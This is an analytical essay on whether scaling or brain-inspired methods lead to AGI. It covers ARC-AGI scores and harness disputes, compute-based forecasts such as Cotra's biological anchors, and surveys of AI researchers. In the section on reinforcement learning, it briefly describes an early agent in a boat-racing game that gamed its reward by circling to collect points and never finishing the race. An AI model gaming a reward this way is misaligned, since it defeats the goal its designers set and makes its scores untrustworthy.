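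The 100 per cent usually quoted for humans combines the results of more than one person. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people tried the hidden puzzles of version 1, scored 97 and 98 per cent, and together solved every one. Ordinary online workers averaged 77 per cent on a public set. On version 2, at least two testers solved each puzzle, but the average tester scored 60 per cent. So the best systems had passed the average person on both versions by February 2026.

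Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of system they surveyed lost more than half its score between versions 1 and 2. They took this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in combining rules, and they considered interactive learning unsolved. The later scores make a fundamental limit hard to believe. Systems took about five years to do well on version 1 and less than one year on version 2. Six months after version 3 appeared, a model scored close to perfect on it.

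A better reason for doubt is that developers may practise for the test, which Chollet wanted to prevent. The winner of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24 per cent on version 2. By contrast, CompressARC, a program with only 76,000 parameters, learned from individual puzzles as it processed them and solved between 20 and 34 per cent of version 1. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the puzzles used to test commercial models pass through the companies' servers, so some could leak.

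### One model, two scores

Version 3 replaced the puzzles with simple video games that have no instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply this to harder levels. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) presented it as a test of whether AI can explore and adapt, not merely follow instructions.

The scoring is unusual. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

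score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore scores 1 per cent, even if it wins. One that needs 26 per cent more actions than the human on every level scores about 63 per cent. The human baseline is demanding because it comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. People can finish every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

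A harness is the software that passes each game screen to the model and manages what the model remembers. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributed the company's poor results to ARC Prize's harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

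OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with "compaction", which summarises older material when space runs out. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. These were ordinary settings in OpenAI's products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were available to all customers and not made for the benchmark. He still ruled out harnesses containing knowledge of the games, and an earlier test supports that exclusion. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

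When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9 per cent with the harness that uses OpenAI's memory settings. With the second harness, it scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning setting at "none", so memory made much more difference than extra reasoning.

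OpenAI treated the higher score as a landmark. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that much of the coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from a different harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8, still an eightfold improvement. TNW also argues that the higher score was achieved by an assembled system, not by the model alone.

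The score from the standard harness is better for comparing companies, because the harness treats them all alike. The higher score seems a fairer measure of what AI can do, since human players also remember their earlier thinking. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

Astra's efficiency matters more than either total. With the memory settings, it needed fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could win. Within these games, a heavily pretrained model learned from less experience than people did. Supporters of scaling have this kind of efficiency in mind when they say that critics should ignore how much pretraining a model needed.

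ARC Prize nevertheless says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action always has the same effect, which is rarely true at work.

### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so it can use what is in its current conversation but isn't changed by it. A human employee gets better at a job over a year, whereas a model starts each day with the same parameters and whatever notes its software has kept. Continual learning would let a model keep improving during use without losing what it had learned before.

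The ARC-AGI-3 results partly measure this problem, because better notes tripled one model's score. They suggest that written memory can substitute for much of learning over the length of a game. They give little evidence that it could do so over a year, when the notes would have to capture skills that are hard to put into words. Developers also can't simply keep training a model on everything it encounters, because new lessons tend to overwrite old ones, and a model that serves millions of customers might pick up bad habits from some of them.

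Rich Sutton and David Silver think the problem starts earlier, with training on human text. Sutton has argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen. He and Silver want agents that act, observe the results and keep learning from them. One precedent is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that Silver worked on. It learned chess without studying human games and beat Stockfish, the program that grandmasters train against.

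Chess has exact rules, a simulator that needs very little compute and an undisputed winner. Most work has none of these, and a badly chosen reward can mislead a system that learns only from reward. Transformer describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI's early agents learned to score by circling and collecting points, so they never finished the race. Language models now receive a lot of reinforcement learning too, so the remaining disagreement is about whether starting from human text helps or hinders them.

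Sutton and Silver's remedy comes mainly from engineering. Reinforcement learning owes something to studies of animals, but nobody built AlphaZero by examining a brain.

### Energy

ARC Prize calculated that a player's brain, which runs on about 20 watts, uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. That much electricity costs about 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game. Astra's best run cost $18,817. The benchmark has 135 games and the run covered only some of them, so it averaged more than $139 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried.

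A model's price covers chips, buildings and the company's margin as well as energy, so the ratio of $139 to 0.067 cents, which is over 200,000, isn't a ratio of energy use. Prices also fall quickly. Vahdati and colleagues report that a good score on version 1 cost $4,500 a puzzle with OpenAI's o3 and about $12 with GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, though they attribute most of the drop to running fewer attempts in parallel.

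Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, observe that running models now uses more energy than training them, and that reasoning models use much more energy per question. They would replace the giant model with many small specialists and a lightweight program that passes each part of a question to the right one. They compare this design to human teams and to Marvin Minsky's theory of the mind as a society of simple agents, but the energy savings come from the engineering principle of keeping unneeded parts switched off.

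Of the alleged gaps, high energy use is the weakest argument against scaling. A machine that did most cognitive work at human level would be AGI even if it drew a megawatt. Its electricity bill would affect how many copies people could afford to run.

### The physical world

Yann LeCun argues that the physical world is much harder for AI than language. Kahn reports that LeCun told an audience at Davos that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. LeCun blames the lack of a world model. An agent can't plan if it can't predict the consequences of its actions, and he thinks no amount of text will teach it to.

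Some evidence suggests that models trained on sequences of symbols do form world models, though not always good ones. In one experiment that Transformer describes, researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and its internal activity came to represent the board. In another, models learned to predict turn-by-turn directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map that researchers recovered from them contained impossible streets, so such models might fail when a road is closed.

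Recent robot results are awkward for LeCun. RoboDojo is a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent in November 2026, compared with 29.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6 for Fable 5.1, released two months earlier. Anthropic says the new model also beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and that its skills extend to robot tasks it was never explicitly trained for. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an Anthropic employee's prediction that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too".

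These are the company's own claims, and the robot was simulated, so its mistakes did no physical damage. Still, the score more than doubled in one release, on a skill that LeCun treats as out of reach for this kind of system. He could answer that Fable 5.2 learned from images as well as text, and that he has always said machines need more than text. That would be fair, but he would then be defending a particular design instead of the claim that companies are scaling the wrong thing.

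His own design uses animals and infants as its standard, but its training method comes from engineering. World models also need a lot of data, and startups are paying people to film themselves doing laundry to supply it. The head of one company that builds these models told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose versions are roughly at the level of GPT-2.

### New ideas

Hassabis reserves the term AGI for a system that can match the best human scientists and artists. He thinks that proposing an important conjecture is much harder than proving one. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now works on neurosymbolic AI, doubts that language models can propose such conjectures at all. He compares a model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has some holes, because the model can only recombine what it has stored. He thinks people keep revising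 a graph of concepts in their heads and can add new concepts to it.

Originality is very difficult to measure, as Cao's own example shows. An engineer asked his company's system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar answer. Scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades, so neither system had clearly invented anything. It's hard to prove that a system trained on so much text came up with an idea itself, and it would be hard to prove for a well-read human too.

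Open problems in mathematics and physics are a better test, because there was no known solution for the model to remember. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat what they have read. But people posed the problems, so Hassabis's distinction still holds. There is no accepted measure of how well a machine chooses what to ask.

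Belova and colleagues, who also support neurosymbolic AI, argue more narrowly that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out precise concepts and rules. They want researchers to write down similar concepts and rules for medicine or law, as networks of linked facts and formal definitions, and use these to generate training examples. But experts often can't state what they know, which is why hand-written rules failed in the 1970s.

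Astra's notes during the games were a kind of algebra, with short codes for objects, positions and planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run programs, it wrote its own maze solver and then added modules for combat and moving guards. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, but he adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is and expects trouble with open-ended tasks.

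He has a point about symbols, but the example supports Sutton at least as well. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, Astra learned to use this notation during training, without a separate symbolic module. If so, symbols help machines reason, but engineers may not need to build them in. The neurosymbolic remedy takes its picture of the mind from psychology and its tools (logic, databases and programming languages) from computer science.

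### From a gap to a remedy

Arguments for brain-inspired AI often start from one of these gaps and conclude that researchers should study the brain. They assume that the brain's solution is the only one, or at least the quickest to find, but the fact that machines are bad at something is not evidence for either assumption.

Memory is a counterexample to both. OpenAI's engineers greatly improved a model's game play with two memory settings already in their products. The settings don't do everything the hippocampus does, but they were good enough for the games and required no neuroscience.

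Human abilities may also be a poor guide to what a machine needs. Marblestone told Transformer that people are not necessarily better than AI at learning in general, and may just be better at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world", such as faces and social situations. An AI that predicts how proteins fold has no use for those instincts, and one that manages an office might use them but could also get them from human writing.

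Sample efficiency is the gap where studying the brain has the most to offer. Nobody can yet train a model on as many words as a child hears and get a child's understanding, so engineers don't have a working method to improve. The genome argument suggests that the instructions for building a brain are short, perhaps a few megabytes. But short instructions can be very hard to interpret, and biologists who have had the human genome for more than 20 years still can't say which parts make children learn quickly. Engineers might find a different solution first by trial and error, since they can test thousands of ideas a year, while each evolutionary trial took a generation.

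Scaled systems might even find the remedy themselves. Marblestone gives the example of continual learning, which scaling doesn't have to solve directly if it produces an AI researcher that can. He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks language models will have difficulty going beyond the methods that produced them. Others expect automated researchers within a year or two.

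## Can the brain tell us when AGI will arrive, even if nobody copies it?

Forecasters can use the brain to estimate when AGI will arrive without assuming that anyone will copy its design. The amount of computation a brain uses should be enough for general intelligence, given the right software, so they can ask when computers will supply that much. They call this kind of computation estimate a biological anchor, whether it is based on the brain's processing speed, a human lifetime or the whole of evolution.

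Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the method to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. Counting the bricks in that bridge shows a builder how many are enough, but not how few a better design could use.

### How fast does the brain compute?

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue that does the first stage of seeing. He assumed that its job is to detect edges and movement, which a computer can do with about 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is 1,000 to 1 million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain. The retina figure is probably too low, since retinas also anticipate movement and adapt to changes in light. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil put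 the whole brain at about 10¹⁶ in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He gives most weight to adding up what the brain's parts do. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Modelling each signal's effect may take only one FLOP, but he allows up to 100 in case it is more complicated, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron, which comes to the same range across all neurons. He expects learning to fit within that range too, and slower chemical signals to add little, even where they matter for behaviour.

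His second method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computing power required to the whole brain. Moravec's retina estimate is one example, but newer neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would put the whole brain at 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith also tries the visual cortex. An efficient image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images a second, roughly a person's pace. He assumes that fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and that the task occupies between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain's capacity. The whole brain would then need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, though he calls the inputs "very made-up".

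The other two methods are rough checks. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This isn't a strict limit on the brain, because its operations needn't resemble a computer's. The last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information around. One comparison suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, and another suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

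Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match what a brain can do, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. His central figure is a thousand times lower than the lowest of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulation, the more demanding task of reproducing a particular brain.

In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them, costing about $100,000, could match Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. There was still no AGI because nobody had the software for it. In machine learning, training produces the software, and it requires running the system many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed about five million games to learn Go.

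### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, therefore asked when a developer would be able to afford the training. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises her 2020 draft report. Her target was "transformative AI", meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term is defined by impact rather than ability, so it isn't quite the same as AGI, though a system that could do most cognitive work would probably meet the definition.

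She considered six estimates of how much computation it took to "train" the human brain, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What the training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
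| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The evolution anchor assumes that about 10²¹ animals are alive at any time, each computing on average as much as a nematode worm, or a few thousand operations a second. Over some 600 million years, that comes to about 10⁴¹ operations. The genome anchor needs far fewer parameters than the neural-network anchors, but each training example lasts for years, as a generation does in evolution.

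Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural-network anchors. She set the model's size by comparison with the brain, and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a model of that size would need. She then had to guess the "effective horizon", which is how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to its parameters helped. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after about a second of human reading time, whereas one that learns to run research projects might not get any for months.

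Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. Long tasks may be chains of short ones. For example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating that step, without training on whole essays. Some reviewers thought all the important tasks might break down like this, which would make the anchors that require the most compute irrelevant.

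To get dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. These assumptions gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and 78 per cent by 2100. Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the brain's size on tasks lasting days or more would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, so the forecast depended heavily on how fast that cost would fall.

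Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. She had revised several assumptions, none of them because of new findings about the brain. The main change was that she lowered her threshold for calling a system transformative. A system that could do most of the work of AI research now qualified, because it could then help to build the rest. Such a system might not need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, so short training horizons looked more plausible. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. The Chinchilla scaling law pushed her estimate later, because it implied that a model of a given size needs more data than she had assumed.

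### The lifetime anchor, worked out

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's central rate the calculation is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Developers passed that total several years ago. Companies no longer publish the training computation of most leading models, so the last two figures in this table are estimates by people outside those companies.

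| Model | Year | Training computation (FLOP) | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

Neither GPT-4 nor Grok 4 is generally accepted as AGI. Uncertainty about the brain's speed probably doesn't explain why. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the brain would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a lifetime, and training Grok 4 took five times that. The brain would have to run at more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for its lifetime total to exceed Grok 4's training compute. Carlsmith doesn't rule out such a speed, but he considers the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones.

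A better explanation is that a lifetime of computation is enough only for a learner as efficient as a child. Brains and language models also divide their computation very differently. Cotra takes three to four words a second as a typical reading speed, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on each word. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and two operations for each, uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a token, about 2,000 times less, but it was trained on far more text than any child hears, which made up for the difference. Two learners can therefore use similar total amounts of computation and end up with quite different abilities.

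The sum also leaves out evolution's contribution. If evolution gave the brain a very good learning algorithm, finding it could have taken a great deal of computation. A developer who has to search for an equally good one would need to count some of the computation used in the search.

Cotra did not rely on the plain calculation. Epoch AI gives her figure for this anchor as about 10²⁷ FLOP, which she then raised to 10²⁸, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. She gave the anchor only 5 per cent of the weight, partly because, if it were right, a system trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft* program, would have had a substantial chance of being transformative, which seemed implausible. Her doubts look justified, but the table refutes only the simple version of the anchor, because Grok 4 used just a twentieth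 of the computation in her adjusted figure.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning about the dangers of AGI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). He wrote it as an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988, when Moravec predicted in his book *Mind Children* that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue more than a decade after that date.

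He argues that the failure was predictable because machines and brains use computation differently. By analogy, nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, since everyone knows that brains and computers use power differently. People find the same argument about computation more convincing only because they know less about how either system uses it. He also expected researchers to find methods that made the calculation irrelevant before anyone could afford brute force, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late as well as badly founded.

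The energy comparison shows that a match in one quantity isn't enough to predict when something will be invented. This is a weaker objection to Cotra's forecast than to Moravec's, because she didn't assume that AGI would arrive once hardware matched the brain. Her neural-network anchors use the brain to set the size of the model, and experiments on machines to estimate how much computation training would take. But nobody has shown that the model needs to be that large.

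Cotra had conceded part of the point in her original report. She thought her model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because of obstacles such as regulation, and understated it in the long term, because researchers would by then have found other ways to build it. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the method was meant to bound timelines, not pinpoint them. On this view, the anchors show that brute force would probably work by some date this century, and ingenuity could bring transformative AI sooner.

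That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it makes the method much less useful as a forecast. An upper limit in the middle of the century doesn't help someone decide whether to prepare for 2030. The limit also rests on Cotra's assumption that enough training of the present kind would work, which critics of scaling deny. Karnofsky replied that any missing breakthrough would have to stay beyond the reach of AI scientists for decades, even with plenty of money and talent, and he found it hard to be confident that it would.

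Critics and defenders also disagree about whether averaging the anchors made sense. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them barely changes the forecast. If so, the extreme anchors would be harmless, but most of the method would also have contributed little to the forecast.

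*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, replies that an absurd anchor casts doubt on the method that produced it, and therefore on the other anchors, even if the extremes cancel. Its example is the evolution anchor, which mostly counts computation by nematodes. That computation seems to have little to do with how humans became intelligent. The post accepts that rough estimates work when each guess is only slightly wrong. If five steps in a calculation are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of about 4.6. The post argues that this fails when one step has no connection with reality, because the answer then has none either.

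### Why the date came out late

Alexander thinks Cotra was right about most of what her contemporaries disputed. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, as she expected, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Her largest error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI's later data put the figure at 200 per cent, or a threefold improvement.

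Her source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a narrow benchmark to be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Alexander cites later research that suggests the opposite, because matching AlexNet was by then an easy task with few improvements left to find, while there was much more room for improvement at the frontier. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

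In 2025, John Crox checked a 2023 version of the model and found that it assumed effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when the real figure was 10.7. For example, the medium-horizon anchor is 10¹¹ times GPT-3's training computation. Closing that gap would take about 20 years, until 2040, at the assumed rate, but less than 11 years, until 2031, at the real one. (Cotra's median was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow down.) When Crox put the newer growth rates into the full model, it gave 2030.

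Alexander notes that 2030 matches the current mood among forecasters, but that agreement doesn't test the forecast. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows whether any of the anchors is close to the amount AGI needs. Events have tested only her assumptions about growth, which aren't based on the brain.

Even the main idea, that computation drives progress, has needed some adjustment. The LessWrong post estimates that GPT-5 was trained with at most about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had used about 100 times as much as their predecessors. Much of the improvement came from reasoning at run time, a use of computation that Cotra hadn't measured. The post counts this in Yudkowsky's favour because he had expected new methods to upset the calculation. Alexander thinks the change was too small to qualify. He seems closer to the truth, since reasoning models still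 run on pretrained networks. But if AGI arrives well before 2050, Yudkowsky will have been right that Cotra's date was too late.

Cotra's guess about training horizons remains unsettled. Alexander considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI. He seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which is the delay before feedback during training, with METR's, which is the length of a task that a finished system can complete. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, and models that learned mostly this way can now do jobs that take people hours. If anything, this supports her short horizon, though reinforcement learning on longer tasks has contributed too.

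A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure may have largely settled the late date in advance. On this view, if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the result sounding reasonable. There is no direct evidence for this, but she acknowledged a related pressure in her 2022 update, writing that a large change of mind would make people doubt her earlier judgement. She added that most of her friends believed in short timelines, which pushed her the other way.

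### What has replaced the anchors

Some forecasters have kept Cotra's treatment of growth and dropped the biology. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, praised her model but used his own estimates of the computation AGI would need. Others start from what AI systems can do. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extends the trend in the length of tasks that systems can complete. If that length doubles every 170 days, they will complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability about four years later, and the post suggests that AI research might speed up substantially from then on. Forecasters also extrapolate effective compute and capability indices, or rely on surveys and prediction markets.

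Forecasters can check these methods every few months, whereas nobody can check how much computation evolution used. But the methods still need an endpoint. The AI Futures team, which includes Kokotajlo, guesses that AI systems will seriously begin to improve themselves once they can handle tasks that take between a few weeks and a few months. At a doubling time of 170 days, choosing three-month tasks instead of two-week tasks as the endpoint moves the forecast back by about 15 months.

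## What have researchers believed about the route since 2012?

AI researchers have answered several polls since 2012 about which methods could lead to human-level machines. Most respondents had worked on AI, so their opinions have some value. But the pollsters asked different people different questions, which limits what anyone can conclude from the results.

### The poll of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

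| Group | Asked | Replied | Median year for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| Participants in the AGI meetings in Oxford, December 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | About 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |

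The first group consisted mostly of theorists, many of them critical of claims that progress would be easy. The AGI group thought the field should return to general intelligence, and most of its members did technical work. AGI researchers were a small minority of the field, but they supplied 42 per cent of the replies, while the most-cited authors supplied 17 per cent. (Several people belonged to more than one group, and their replies count once in each.)

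The first question was which research approaches "might contribute the most" to HLMI. Respondents could tick as many as they liked.

| Kind of approach | Answers, with the share of respondents who ticked each |
|---|---|
| The mind and the brain | Cognitive science (47.9%), algorithms from computational neuroscience (42.0%), integrated cognitive architectures (42.0%), whole brain emulation (29.0%) |
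| The ingredients of scaling | Neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%), large datasets (35.5%) |
| Bodies | Embodied systems (34.9%), robotics (4.1%) |
| Evolution and swarms | Evolutionary methods (29.0%), swarm intelligence (13.6%) |
| Logic and mathematics | Logic-based systems (21.3%), Bayesian nets (2.6%), the theory of algorithmic complexity (20.7%) |
| Something else | A method nobody knows yet (32.5%), another method that at least one researcher knows (23.7%), no method at all (17.8%) |

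The three most popular answers all concerned the mind or the brain, but their lead was small, with only about 21 more people ticking cognitive science than large datasets. The percentages add up to more than 470, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes, and a tick meant only that an approach might help. The totals also don't show how many people ticked neural networks, hardware and data together, which would be the closest measure of support for scaling.

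Support for neuroscience came mainly from people outside the field. Of the 170 respondents, 107 were computer scientists, 14 came from psychology or cognitive science, and only three came from biology or neuroscience. So the result doesn't reflect brain researchers promoting their own field, but few of the people who chose "computational neuroscience" can have known first-hand how hard it is to derive algorithms from the brain.

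Whole brain emulation was the only approach on which Müller and Bostrom found a significant difference between the groups. In the AGI group, 46 per cent chose it, compared with none of the most-cited authors. About two-thirds of those who chose it came from the AGI meetings, so the overall figure of 29 per cent reflects the make-up of the sample more than opinion in the field.

Some answers are hard to take literally. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven ticked "never" when asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance of existing. Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the particular options, which they called an "eclectic mix". They included the list partly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before giving dates.

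The median respondent gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of existing by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The mean year for the 50 per cent chance was 2081, later than the median because the form accepted years up to 5000 and a few people gave very late years.

Müller and Bostrom had expected that people who favoured a particular approach might also favour particular dates, with those who considered a body essential expecting a longer wait, for example. They found no relevant correlation, perhaps because respondents ticked so many boxes that few had a single preferred route. Or respondents may have based their dates on a general impression of how fast AI was moving rather than on any particular method.

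Another worry was that sceptics hadn't replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that sceptics had avoided the survey, but three answers are too few to rule this out.

### Doubts about scaling, 2022 to 2025

By 2022, scaling was a position that researchers could accept or reject. In May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They report the answers of 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified.

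Only 17 per cent of respondents agreed that, given all the computation and data "that could come to exist this century", "scaled-up implementations of established existing ..." would be enough "to practically solve any important real-world problem" in NLP. On average, respondents guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree, the largest misjudgement in the survey.

The statement sets a very high standard, because anyone who can think of one important problem that scaling won't solve should reject it. Far more respondents, 57 per cent, agreed with a milder statement that recent large-scale machine learning was a significant step towards AGI (which they could define for themselves). Many NLP researchers therefore thought that scaling was helping but did not think it would be enough.

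Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that some important problems would need strong assumptions that experts build into a system before it learns, such as rules of grammar or basic operations modelled on human thought. This view is closer to the brain-inspired route. And 61 per cent thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would draw clearly on the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues found this surprising, since the leading systems of 2022 used little from cognitive science beyond rough versions of neurons and attention.

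The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025. It had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them from universities. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. The question covered every current approach, not only the language models named in the article's headline.

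The figure may also rest on fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about (AAAI, 2025). About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 per cent those on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 per cent those on embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If the questions on AGI attracted a similar share, between about 150 and 260 people answered them, probably those most interested in the subject.

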